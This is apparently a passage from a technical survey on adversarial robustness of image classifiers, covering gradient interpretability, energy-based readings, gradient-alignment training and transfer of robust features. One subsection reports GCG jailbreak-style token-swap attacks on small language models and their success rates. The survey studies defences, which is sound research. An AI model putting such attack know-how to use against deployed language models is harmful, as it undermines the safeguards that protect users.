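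This theorem is close to a restatement, and it does not explain why training would produce either property or why people would find such a gradient readable. The two ratios can also differ for larger noise, depending on how sharply the manifold curves.

### What an ideal classifier ignores

A gradient can follow the data manifold and still highlight pixels that are irrelevant to the class. For example, replacing the grass behind a dog with sand gives another natural photograph, but it should not change the label "dog". Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal and a distractor. The signal is the smallest set of pixels for which the remaining pixels, the distractor, have the same distribution in every class. Changes to the signal alone make up what they call the signal manifold.

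Their second theorem concerns the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best one possible for someone who knows exactly how each class generates its images. Its gradient is the score of one class minus the average score of all the classes, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\,\nabla_x \log p(x \mid j)$$

Suppose an image is a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3. At a background pixel, the scores of both classes might be 2, so the gradient is $2 - (0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 2) = 0$. At a pixel on the ear, the cat score might be 3 and the dog score $-1$, so the gradient is $3 - (0.7 \times 3 - 0.3 \times 1) = 1.2$. Only the ear contributes to the ideal gradient, which therefore lies on the signal manifold.

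The proof relies on some strong assumptions, including that the class scores lie along the data manifold. The ideal classifier is undefined off the manifold, where natural images have zero probability, so Srinivas and colleagues add noise to the data to define it there. The cancellation also requires the object and the background to vary independently within each class, which the definition of a distractor does not guarantee. For example, if one class contains animals that match their background and the other contains animals that do not, the background alone may carry no information about the class, but the best classifier still has to use it.

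Some datasets have no distractor. In ordinary MNIST the background is always black, and in a dataset with many varied classes the background often helps identify the class. The blue sky behind the horses would then be part of the signal, and even an ideal classifier's gradient should highlight it.

Two further steps in the explanation are hypotheses. The first is that people find gradients readable exactly when those gradients lie on the signal manifold. The second is that robust training makes networks insensitive to changes off that manifold. Srinivas and colleagues offer arguments and experiments for both but say they have no rigorous theory of the second.

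### Why robust training might favour the manifold

The second hypothesis is surprising because the usual training methods use no information about the manifold. An input-gradient penalty shrinks the gradient equally in all directions, and a norm ball allows changes in all of them.

The classification loss, however, depends only on the network's outputs at real images. In the two-pixel example, every training image lies on the horizontal line, so the horizontal slope of 3 helps to separate the classes while the vertical slope of 4 has no effect on the loss. A penalty on the squared length of the gradient starts at 25. Training can lower it to 9 without losing accuracy by removing the vertical slope. Any further reduction has to come from the horizontal slope and makes the classes harder to separate.

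For linear models with a squared-error loss, this argument is exact. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, makes the model's weights a weighted sum of the training inputs. If the inputs all lie in a flat subspace, so do the weights, and input changes perpendicular to the subspace do not affect the output. In a deep network, the same weights determine the output's slopes in every direction, so training may be unable to remove the slopes perpendicular to the data without disturbing those along it.

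### Three regimes of robustness

To test the account, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with an input-gradient penalty, randomized-smoothing noise, or adversarial training against $L_2$ attacks. They varied each method's strength from almost nothing to far too much and repeated the training with ten random seeds.

They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, which compressed each image to 128 numbers and rebuilt it. Varying those numbers slightly gives 128 directions that lead to other plausible images. The remaining 2,944 directions count as off-manifold. They then added random changes of a fixed size in each set of directions and measured how much the network's class probabilities shifted.

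With little or no robust training, the networks reacted more to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones. Stronger training steadily reduced the off-manifold reaction while the on-manifold reaction stayed about the same. Eventually the on-manifold reaction fell too, and accuracy fell steeply with it. All three methods followed this course, which Srinivas and colleagues divide into three regimes:

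| Regime | Reaction off the manifold | Reaction on the manifold | Accuracy | Similarity of gradient to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | strong | normal | high | low |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | weak | normal | high | highest |
| Excessive robustness | weak | falling | falling steeply | falling |

This explains why the similarity between a network's gradient and the score of a diffusion model peaks at a moderate level of robustness. Moderate robust training removes mostly the part of the gradient that points off the manifold. Once that part is gone, the network can become less sensitive only by losing sensitivity to real differences between classes, and the gradient loses the features that made it readable. Srinivas and colleagues conclude that a network should not be more robust than the Bayes-optimal classifier, a limit that standard robustness benchmarks do not take into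 account.

The data-manifold explanation also accounts for the network that Aggarwal and colleagues trained with a perturbation limit of 1/255, which gained readable gradients without losing clean accuracy. Giving up sensitivity to off-manifold changes should reduce accuracy less than giving up anything else.

The measurements do not quite establish what the first theorem describes, though. A random change of fixed size tests the average sensitivity per direction, and there are 23 times as many directions off the manifold as on it. If a network reacted equally to both kinds of change, about 96% of its gradient's squared length would still lie off the manifold. For half of it to lie on the manifold, on-manifold changes would have to move the output almost five times as much as off-manifold changes. The crossover between the two reactions is therefore a step towards on-manifold gradients, but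 after it, a gradient can still be mostly off the manifold.

The data-manifold explanation also conflicts with the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which new networks learned to classify real images from adversarial changes alone. If those changes only led away from natural images, the networks should have learned nothing from them. Both results could hold if an autoencoder that compresses each image to 128 numbers discards fine patterns that occur in photographs and predict the label. The autoencoder test would then count sensitivity to these patterns as off-manifold, although they belong to the data.

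Srinivas and colleagues tested the signal manifold directly in a smaller experiment. They placed each MNIST digit above or below a fixed letter "A", which carried no information about the class, and added noise to one or the other. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network. This supports the second hypothesis in a case where the signal is known, much as the BlockMNIST test of Shah and colleagues does.

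The comparison with the diffusion score raises a different problem. Srinivas and colleagues took the gradients of logits, and on CIFAR-10 they added up the gradients of all ten logits before comparing the sum with the score. As Srinivas and Fleuret had shown, logit gradients can change without affecting any prediction, whereas the theorem about ideal classifiers concerns the gradient of a log-probability. The similarity they measured therefore depends partly on something that the theorem does not cover. (They saw the same pattern when they compared one class at a time, but a single logit has the same freedom.)

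### Reading a classifier as an energy model

The freedom in the logits has a use. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, pointed out that it leaves room for a model of the images themselves. Let $f_y(x)$ be the logit for class $y$. One can treat its exponential as an unnormalised probability density for the image and the class together, then add up the classes to get a density for the image alone:

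$$p(x, y) = \frac{\exp f_y(x)}{Z} \qquad\qquad p(x) = \frac{\sum_y \exp f_y(x)}{Z}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the total probability equal to 1. Nobody can compute it for a deep network, but dividing the first expression by the second cancels it and gives $p(y \mid x)$, the usual softmax, so the classifier's predictions stay the same.

The corresponding energies, which are low where the density is high, are

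$$E(x, y) = -f_y(x) \qquad\qquad E(x) = -\log\sum_y \exp f_y(x)$$

The second is the total score that Yin and colleagues used for dual adversarial training, with the sign reversed. Since $Z$ does not depend on the image, the gradient of a logit equals the gradient of the log-density that the network implies for that class. If this density matched that of real photographs of the class, moving along the logit's gradient would make an image more like a typical one.

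Ordinary training does nothing to make them match, because the classification loss is the same for logits of 2 and 1 as for logits of 7 and 6. In the energy reading, however, an image with the second pair is about 148 times as probable as one with the first ($e^5 \approx 148$).

Grathwohl and colleagues added a term that does depend on this difference. Their training program makes images by following the gradient of $\log p(x)$ for 20 steps, with a little noise at each step. It then adjusts the weights to make these images less probable and real ones more probable. The resulting network had 92.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. They also started from noise and changed the image until the network gave "car" a probability above 90%. With a standard network, the result was still unstructured static, but with the energy-trained network it had visible parts of cars. Training for density can therefore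 produce readable changes without any adversarial examples, although the training was unstable and often had to be restarted.

Adversarial training has a similar structure, because it also follows an input gradient to make an image and then adjusts the weights to counteract the result. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, worked out the connection by writing the classification loss as a difference of energies:

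$$L(\theta, x, y) = E(x, y) - E(x)$$

An attack raises the loss, usually by finding a point near a real image where $E(x,y)$ is high. Training then lowers the energy at that point. Repeating this around every training image should leave $E(x,y)$ low and fairly flat near real data. Generating an image by moving towards lower energy would then lead to a point near real images. In a standard network, the low-energy region may lie elsewhere, in which case the same procedure leads away from natural images.

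Zhu and colleagues tracked these energies over 50 rounds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. As expected, attacks raised $E(x,y)$ and weight updates lowered it. The updates had no consistent effect on $E(x)$, which suggests that adversarial training leaves the density of images in general poorly determined. The images they generated looked better when they lowered only $E(x,y)$ and ignored $E(x)$.

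They also trained ordinary classifiers on images with random noise. With weak noise, the generated objects were hard to recognise. With noise three times as strong, cars, birds and ships became recognisable, although clean accuracy hardly changed. In the energy account, random noise also moves real images to nearby high-energy points, but less efficiently than an attack, so it has to be larger. Kaur and colleagues had also found readable gradients after noise training.

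The freedom in the logits again weakens the argument, because adding the same function to both energies would not change any step of adversarial training. The equations of Zhu and colleagues therefore do not guarantee the low, flat $E(x,y)$ that they observed. Some other property of the network or of gradient descent must constrain the common part of the logits.

Jiang and colleagues measured how much attacks change the energy of CIFAR-10 images. TRADES, in the table below, is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images.

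| Training method | Mean energy difference, clean to attacked | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.18 | 0.06% |
| Energy training (Grathwohl and colleagues) | 5.93 | 7.3% |
| PGD adversarial training | 1.46 | 55.1% |
| TRADES | 1.01 | 56.1% |
| Joint training (Jiang and colleagues) | 0.89 | 66.1% |

The order is the same in both columns. This supports the energy account less than it seems to, because a network whose loss barely rises under attack will usually show a small change in energy as well. The second row is more informative, because it indicates that a good model of the images is not enough to resist a strong attack. Grathwohl and colleagues had found their network considerably more robust than a standard one, but in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack with an $L_\infty$ limit was only 4.3%.

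Jiang and colleagues also describe work by Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024), who recast TRADES as an energy-based model and found that attacks aimed at a particular wrong class affect the energy differently from attacks meant to cause any error. A full account would have to treat the two kinds of attack separately.

### Training the gradients directly

Robustness makes gradients readable. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) tested whether readable gradients also make a network robust. They trained networks to have readable gradients without showing them any attacked images, and then measured their robustness.

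Their training loss adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\sum_{c}\Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x f_c(x),\; g(x,c)\big)\Big]$$

For every class $c$, the penalty uses cosine similarity to compare the gradient of that class's logit with a target $g(x,c)$, which represents how the image should change to look more like the class. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. An input-gradient penalty, by contrast, shrinks the gradient and ignores its direction.

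Nobody has the correct target gradients, so Ganz and colleagues tried four substitutes. The simplest is $g(x,c) = r_c - x$, the direction from the current image $x$ to $r_c$, one arbitrary training image chosen for class $c$. Two others replace $r_c$ with the average image of the class, or with the image most similar to $x$ in a sample of the class. The fourth uses a diffusion model to estimate the gradient of the ideal classifier, as the score for class $c$ minus the score for images of any class.

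The diffusion model works on noisy images, and Ganz and colleagues chose an intermediate noise level. They did so because the two estimates are nearly identical when there is too little noise, which makes their difference meaningless, and the difference has little to do with the image when there is too much.

They began with a two-dimensional problem that shows what the penalty is meant to do. All the data lay on a straight line, in clusters that alternated between two classes. A small network with ordinary training classified every test point correctly, but its boundary ran so close to the line that an attacker could reduce accuracy to zero by moving points slightly off it. With the most-similar-example targets, the boundary moved away from the line and accuracy under the same attack rose to 75.5%. The attacker could not move a point far enough along the line to reach a cluster of the other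 class, so the original weakness was entirely off the manifold.

On CIFAR-10, they trained ResNet-18 networks and tested them with AutoAttack:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, $L_2$ limit 0.5 | Robust accuracy, $L_\infty$ limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Aligned to one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Aligned to class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
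| Aligned to most similar image | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Aligned to diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, $L_\infty$ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |
| Adversarial, $L_2$ | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |

These are substantial gains for networks that never trained on an attack. AutoAttack includes a random search that uses no gradients, so hidden gradients alone can't explain the gains. Adversarial training still gives better results against the attack used in training, along with higher clean accuracy. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, which uses a larger network, established adversarial training methods reach 50% to 56% accuracy against $L_\infty$ AutoAttack, about twice the best figure for gradient alignment.

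The aligned network was more robust when attacks exceeded the usual limit. With an $L_2$ limit of 1, its robust accuracy was 30.4%, compared with 18.8% for the network trained on $L_2$ attacks of size 0.5. Ganz and colleagues also added the penalty to existing methods. It raised the $L_\infty$ robust accuracy of TRADES from 43.5% to 45.8% and its clean accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points.

Gradient alignment clearly outperformed adversarial training on STL, which has only 5,000 training images of 96 by 96 pixels. Diffusion targets gave 74.8% clean accuracy and 66.0% robust accuracy at an $L_2$ limit of 0.5, compared with 55.0% and 46.0% for adversarial training against $L_2$ attacks. Adversarial training is known to need a lot of data, so the small dataset favoured an alternative.

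### How much is just regularisation

The CIFAR-10 result for a single image per class is awkward for the data-manifold explanation. An arbitrary photograph of a ship shows little about how a particular frog should change to look like a ship, and subtracting the frog from it gives a double image with the frog in negative. Yet these targets gave 46.6% robust accuracy at the $L_2$ limit, more than four fifths of what the diffusion model achieved. If crude targets work almost as well as principled ones, much of the benefit may come from regularisation, meaning any constraint that keeps the network's function simple.

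A short calculation shows how this could happen. If the gradient of each logit were exactly $r_c - x$, the logit would have to be

$$f_c(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - r_c\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

The network would then choose the class whose photograph is closest to the input. The difference between two logits would be linear in the image, with weights equal to one photograph minus the other. Such a classifier is very smooth, and since photographs consist mostly of large shapes and gradual shading, faint static barely affects it. It would also classify badly, and the trained networks resemble it only in part, because the penalty constrains just the direction of the gradient and training must also reduce the classification loss. But the penalty still favours smoothness, whether or not the target means anything to a person.

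Other results from the same experiments, however, suggest that the quality of the target matters. With a vision transformer in place of the ResNet, one image per class gave 15.5% robust accuracy at the $L_2$ limit, while diffusion targets gave 61.0%. Diffusion targets also had a clear advantage on the ResNet under $L_\infty$ attack.

But Ganz and colleagues chose the penalty's strength, $\lambda$, separately for each kind of target. It was 0.2 for the single-image targets and 1.5 for the diffusion targets on the ResNet, and 0.1 and 3 on the transformer. The diffusion targets may therefore have worked better partly because the network could follow them more closely without losing accuracy. Their finding that robustness and visible alignment both rise with $\lambda$ has the same problem, since a larger $\lambda$ means more regularisation of every kind.

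A fairer control would give each class a smooth but meaningless target, such as a blurred random pattern, and tune $\lambda$ in the same way. If such a network were just as robust, the resemblance to human perception would be incidental to robustness. None of the four targets that Ganz and colleagues tested is meaningless in this sense, since even the single photographs show the right class.

Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, came closer to such a control, though for a different purpose. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 so that the loss gradient pointed in the same direction as the input image, and applied the same rule to the activations of the next layers. This target contains no information about what another class looks like. If the gradient is parallel to the image, a small step along it only scales the image up or down, and small changes perpendicular to the image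 have no first-order effect on the loss.

Lin and colleagues' network kept 74.6% accuracy under ordinary PGD, compared with 24.6% for an adversarially trained network. They tested only images that all the compared networks classified correctly when unaltered. A version of PGD that aims at particular wrong classes and adjusts its own step size reduced their network's accuracy to 19.4%. This lower figure is the relevant one, and the most damaging attack on the adversarially trained network left it with 21.6%, so the large advantage disappears. The AutoAttack results cannot settle the comparison because they show 86% accuracy even for the undefended network, although one of AutoAttack's own components reduced that network's accuracy to almost zero when run separately.

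Part of the apparent robustness therefore came from a gradient that sends simple attacks in a useless direction. But the undefended network had 0% accuracy against the targeted attack, so aligning gradients with something that contains no information about other classes gave some real resistance. This favours the regularisation explanation. Claims about gradient alignment should be tested with targeted attacks in particular, because a method that shapes the gradient can easily mislead an attacker who relies on it.

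### Trials on text models

Text offers another way to separate meaning from regularisation, since image-like smoothness of the target plays no role there. In *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025) first applied the penalty of Ganz and colleagues to a classifier of product reviews. DistilBERT, a small language model with fixed weights, turned each review into a list of numbers. The classifier chose among 12 classes, one for each combination of four languages and three ratings. For each class, the target gradient pointed from the review's numbers to those of a random review in that class.

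This improved accuracy in all five attack settings, for example from 36.5% to 48.1% in one of them. Gabrielli and colleagues also trained a classifier to align its gradients with the input itself, much as Lin and colleagues did for images. That classifier did worse than the one with no penalty in every setting, with 28.3% in the same example. In these tests, the direction of the target mattered, and regularisation alone did not help. However, the attacks made small changes to numerical vectors, and these are easier to defend against than changes of wording. A penalty that fails on a review classifier may also still work on images.

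The method does not carry over directly to a model that generates text. Such a model chooses among thousands of possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and calculating a separate gradient for each would take too much computation. Gabrielli and colleagues instead trained a small model on simple children's stories both to predict the next token and to identify tokens of its input from the gradient of the loss at those positions. They call this inverse language modelling. They tried six versions, which differed in the tokens the model had to recover and in how it used the gradient.

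Gabrielli and colleagues attacked each version with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which swaps tokens until a nonsensical prompt makes a chosen continuation likely. The attack succeeded 95.9% of the time against the ordinary model, between 82.8% and 89.3% against five of the six versions, and only 0.8% against the sixth. They repeated the training and got the same result, but could not explain it.

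The most robust versions were not the best at recovering their input, though they should have been if readable gradients were the cause. When asked to reconstruct the missing start of a text, the ordinary model recovered 20.9% of the tokens and the best new version barely more, at 22.5%. The version that almost completely resisted the GCG attack recovered 2.9%. Since GCG uses gradients to choose its swaps, that version may just have gradients that are useless to the attack. The obvious next test would be an attack that doesn't use gradients.

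## Transfer of robust features to new tasks

The weak-feature and data-manifold explanations both imply that adversarial training removes faint patterns and keeps larger ones. If the larger patterns also appear in pictures of other things, a robust network should be a good starting point for tasks it wasn't trained on. Engineers call this reuse transfer learning, and rely on it when a new task has too few labelled images to train a network from scratch.

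Fixed-feature transfer keeps the pretrained weights and trains only a new linear classifier on the network's representation. Full-network transfer starts from the pretrained weights and retrains all of them, which takes more computation but usually gives higher accuracy.

### Lower accuracy, better transfer

There was good reason to expect robust networks to transfer badly. Kornblith, Shlens and Le had found that ImageNet networks with higher accuracy also transfer better, and robust networks have lower accuracy. On the other hand, one can recover an image from a robust representation, so the representation may keep information that other tasks need. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tested which consideration matters more in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*

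They trained four sizes of ResNet on ImageNet, each in a standard version and in robust versions with $L_2$ perturbation limits from 0.01 to 5. A limit of 3 reduced the ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 75.8% to 62.8%. They then transferred the networks to 12 datasets, choosing the best architecture, training settings and perturbation limit for each one. The final figures are averages over ten new trials with different random seeds, which reduces the effect of a single lucky run. However, they still chose the best robust network from many more candidates than the best standard one.

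| Dataset | Fixed features, standard | Fixed features, robust | Full network, standard | Full network, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 48.4% | 50.8% | 75.9% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 90.0% | 92.5% | 94.9% | 95.7% |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.9% | 85.2% | 86.5% | 87.9% |
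| Cars | 44.5% | 51.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| DTD (textures) | 70.3% | 70.4% | 76.1% | 77.1% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Food | 65.7% | 69.3% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| Pets | 91.9% | 92.1% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.0% | 58.8% | 63.9% | 65.0% |

With fixed features, the robust networks made about a quarter as many errors on CIFAR-10 as the standard ones, but the two were nearly tied on textures, flowers and pets. With full-network transfer, the largest gain was three points, on CIFAR-100, and there was almost no difference on four datasets. The large fixed-feature gains have limited practical value, because retraining a whole standard network gave higher accuracy on all 12 datasets than the best robust network with fixed features.

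Salman and colleagues also used ResNet-50 networks as starting points for object detection, which draws a box around each object, and instance segmentation, which traces its outline. The best robust starting point beat their standard one on every task, but the gains were small. In object detection on the COCO dataset, a slightly different standard ResNet-50 scored 0.07 points higher than the best robust network. The detection software's settings had originally been tuned for that standard network.

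### Accuracy and width

Accuracy still matters when the perturbation limit is fixed. Salman and colleagues trained six other architectures with an $L_2$ limit of 3, and their ImageNet accuracy ranged from 41% to 66%. ImageNet accuracy accounted for 97% of the variation in their full-network accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 79% for standard versions of the same architectures. They concluded that accuracy and robustness each help transfer, but that increasing robustness usually lowers accuracy.

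For DenseNet-161, the most accurate of these architectures, this trade-off depends on the task. The robust version did better than the standard version on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but worse on the other five datasets reported. On Pets, for example, it scored 91.9%, compared with 94.6% for the standard version.

Robust networks also benefited more from width. On CIFAR-100 with fixed features, standard ResNet-50 networks of normal, double and quadruple width reached 57.9%, 60.1% and 57.7% accuracy. Robust networks of the same widths, trained with a perturbation limit of 3, reached 79.4%, 80.6% and 81.1%.

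The widest network's results cast doubt on some of the gains, however. Training it with an $L_2$ limit of 0.01 raised its fixed-feature accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.8% to 89.9%. The same training changed the accuracy of the three smaller networks by at most 2.5 points, and lowered it for two of them. Spread evenly over an image, a change of $L_2$ length 0.01 moves each colour value by less than a hundredth of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. Training with such a small limit can hardly make a network ignore much, so the standard version of the widest network may have transferred unusually badly.

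This matters because the widest network gave the best robust fixed-feature result on every dataset. Without that network, the gain on Food shrinks from 3.6 points to about 0.2, and on SUN397 the best standard network outperforms the best robust one. The gain on CIFAR-10 is still about 14 points.

### Small pictures made large

The best perturbation limit varies widely between datasets. With fixed features, training a ResNet-50 with a limit of 3 raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.6% to 94.8% but lowered it on Pets from 90.9% to 82.5%. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide and must be enlarged sevenfold for a network that takes 224-pixel inputs. Salman and colleagues found that accuracy was highest with limits of 1 to 3 on both CIFAR datasets, and mostly with limits about ten times smaller on the others.

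They suggested that the best limit depends on how fine the differences between classes are. In their example, every image is black except for one pixel, which has the value $\delta$ in one class and 0 in the other. A standard network can in principle separate the classes however small $\delta$ is. A network trained with a limit larger than $\delta$ has learned to ignore differences of that size, so its features may not separate the classes. Enlarging the image sevenfold turns the pixel into a block of about 49 pixels, which multiplies the $L_2$ distance between the classes by about seven. If $\delta$ is 0.5, the distance grows to about 3.5, which exceeds a limit of 3.

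To test this, Salman and colleagues shrank the images in all 12 datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again. The datasets then behaved similarly, and the best limit for a ResNet-50 with fixed features was between 1 and 5 on every one. They treat this as support for their hypothesis but not proof, because resolution is only a rough measure of how fine the differences are.

The test also suggests that much of the robust features' advantage on CIFAR may come from tolerating blurry, enlarged images. On Pets, the standard ResNet-50 was more accurate than a robust version trained with a limit of 1 on the original photographs (90.9% against 87.8%), but less accurate when the images were shrunk (54.0% against 70.2%).

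### When labelled images are scarce

In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) varied the number of labelled images in the new task. They started from a standard ResNet-50 and three robust ones, and usually retrained the last three blocks of layers along with a new classifier. The table compares the standard network with the robust one trained at an $L_2$ limit of 3.

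| Images for the new task | House numbers, standard | House numbers, robust | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.5% | 37.9% | 48.5% | 51.9% |
| 400 | 37.3% | 62.0% | 66.8% | 71.7% |
| 1,600 | 62.1% | 77.8% | 79.7% | 83.8% |
| 6,400 | 82.6% | 90.5% | 87.3% | 90.9% |
| 25,600 | 92.2% | 94.4% | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| All | 95.3% | 96.0% | 95.4% | 95.9% |

The robust network's advantage was largest with a few hundred images and almost disappeared with the full datasets. With all 73,257 house-number images, a network trained from scratch did better than either pretrained network, at 96.5%. Robust pretraining is therefore most useful when labels are scarce, which is also when people most need transfer learning. But all six datasets in this experiment contain small images that Utrera and colleagues enlarged, so tolerance of blur may account for much of the advantage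 here too.

Training with random noise instead of adversarial examples can also improve transfer. Utrera and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with random Gaussian noise. It transferred better than the standard network on all six datasets, though not as well as the adversarially trained networks. Its ImageNet accuracy was 74.0%, compared with 57.9% for the robust network in the table. Aggarwal and colleagues had seen a similar effect of noise on handwritten digits.

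Shafahi and colleagues had earlier found the opposite. Their robust ImageNet network transferred worse to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than a standard one did. Utrera and colleagues point out that that study used an $L_\infty$ limit, whereas their own best results came from an $L_2$ limit. The norm can't be the whole explanation, because Salman and colleagues found that networks trained with $L_\infty$ limits also transferred better than standard ones to both datasets.

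### Shape and texture

Geirhos and colleagues had shown that standard ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture, whereas people rely more on shape. Their Stylized ImageNet dataset contains photographs redrawn in the style of various paintings, which replaces the textures but mostly keeps the outlines. Without further training, Utrera and colleagues' robust network classified 20.1% of these images correctly and the standard one 11.4%. After fine-tuning on such images, the scores were 64.2% and 36.1%.

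A weaker preference for texture is not enough to explain why adversarially trained networks transfer better, although a preference for shape could help, since a shape looks much the same in a photograph and a sketch. Salman and colleagues tested networks trained on Stylized ImageNet, which discourages reliance on texture without any attacks. The adversarially trained networks transferred better on every dataset in that comparison.

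Utrera and colleagues also examined which training images most affected a network's predictions. They used influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test image would change if one training image counted slightly more:

$$-\,g_{\text{train}}^\top H^{-1} g_{\text{test}}$$

Here $g_{\text{train}}$ and $g_{\text{test}}$ are the gradients of the loss on the two images with respect to the weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. After fine-tuning on 3,200 CIFAR-10 images, the most influential training image had the same label as the test image 78.6% of the time for the robust network and 55.1% for the standard one. The robust network's accuracy was about four points higher, which is too little to explain that gap.

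Utrera and colleagues concluded that robust networks learn from similar-looking examples, much as people do. Their result shows that images of the same class affect one another more strongly in the robust network. However, a shared label is a weak test of whether two images look alike, and the evidence for visual similarity comes from a small set of pictures.

### Whether robustness itself transfers

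A robust network can be a good starting point for a new task without staying robust on it. According to Utrera and colleagues, Shafahi and colleagues found that a robust network loses more robustness as more of its layers are retrained. Ordinary fine-tuning does not train the network to keep ignoring small changes to its input.

Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, studied resistance to common image damage rather than adversarial attacks. They fully retrained four of Salman and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 networks for object detection and for semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel. They measured how much each network's score fell, as a share of its score on clean images, under 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur and snow.

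On ImageNet, the network trained with an $L_2$ limit of 0.1 was the most robust of the four to image corruption. After retraining, it lost the largest share of its score to corruption on both new tasks. Networks trained with larger limits lost a smaller share, but they also had lower scores on clean images. Yamada and Otani concluded that adversarial training does not help robustness transfer.

Their results support the narrower conclusion that the ranking on ImageNet does not predict the ranking on new tasks. Larger limits went with smaller relative losses, but a network can lose a smaller share of its score and still do worse on damaged images. The experiment included no attacks, so it cannot show whether resistance to adversarial examples survives.

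Architecture made a bigger difference. A small Swin Transformer with no robust training lost less after full retraining than two ResNet-50 networks trained to withstand image damage. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-50 withstood damage better than either of the two specially trained ones.

The falling clean scores also limit what we can conclude from Salman and colleagues' detection results. They report the best robust network for each task, so strong adversarial training could still make detection worse.

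### Relying on the background

Features can also transfer badly if they depend on something that merely accompanied the object in training. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, showed why adversarial training can encourage this. They studied a linear model that predicts a number $y$ from core features, which determine $y$, and spurious features, which are only correlated with the core ones. With weights $\theta$, an attacker can raise the squared error on an input $x$ to

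$$\big(|y - \langle x, \theta\rangle| + \epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

where $p$ is the norm that limits the attack. An $L_2$ attack therefore does damage in proportion to the ordinary length of the weights ($q = 2$). For an $L_\infty$ attack, what matters is the sum of their absolute values ($q = 1$).

Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature are nearly always equal. Weights of 1 and 0 on them then predict about as well as weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Under an $L_2$ attack, the attacker can shift the output by $\epsilon$ with the first pair and about $0.71\epsilon$ with the second, so training favours using both features. Under an $L_\infty$ attack, the shift is $\epsilon$ either way. But if the spurious feature is three times as large, a weight of one third on it alone is enough, and the shift falls to $\epsilon/3$. Training against $L_\infty$ attacks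 then also favours the spurious feature.

Moayeri and colleagues tested how much 20 robust networks rely on image backgrounds, half trained with $L_2$ limits and half with $L_\infty$ limits. They used ImageNet-9, in which objects cut from photographs are pasted onto new backgrounds, taken either from the same class or at random. A larger difference in accuracy between same-class and random backgrounds indicates more reliance on the background. This difference was larger than in the standard networks for nine of the ten $L_2$ networks and five of the ten $L_\infty$ networks. Random backgrounds reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with an $L_2$ limit of 5 by 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the standard version.

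Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in a transfer task, Waterbirds, in which networks classify birds as land birds or waterbirds. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the type of bird. The researchers kept each network's features fixed and trained a new linear classifier on them. When the background did not match the bird, all ten $L_2$ networks and six of the ten $L_\infty$ networks lost more accuracy than the standard networks.

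ObjectNet, a set of household photographs with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints, gave a similar result. Robust networks did worse on it than their lower ImageNet accuracy would predict. They did about as well as predicted when blur or noise damaged both the object and the background.

These results are compatible with a preference for shape, since a plain background, like the blue sky behind the horses, can also survive a small attack. Robust features should therefore transfer worst when a correlation between object and background in the training data does not hold in the new task.

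### CLIP and other large encoders

The robust networks of 2020 were compared with standard networks trained on the same million or so ImageNet photographs. Many newer systems instead start from encoders such as CLIP, which was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. CLIP can classify images without further training by comparing an image's embedding with those of captions naming the classes. One version reaches 95.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way, about the same as Salman and colleagues' best robust network with a linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

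Adversarial training of CLIP usually means a short period of extra training on ImageNet. One method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match attacked images to captions with the correct label. Another, FARE, uses no labels and keeps the embedding of an attacked image close to the original encoder's embedding of the clean image:

$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x+\delta)\|_2^2\Big]$$

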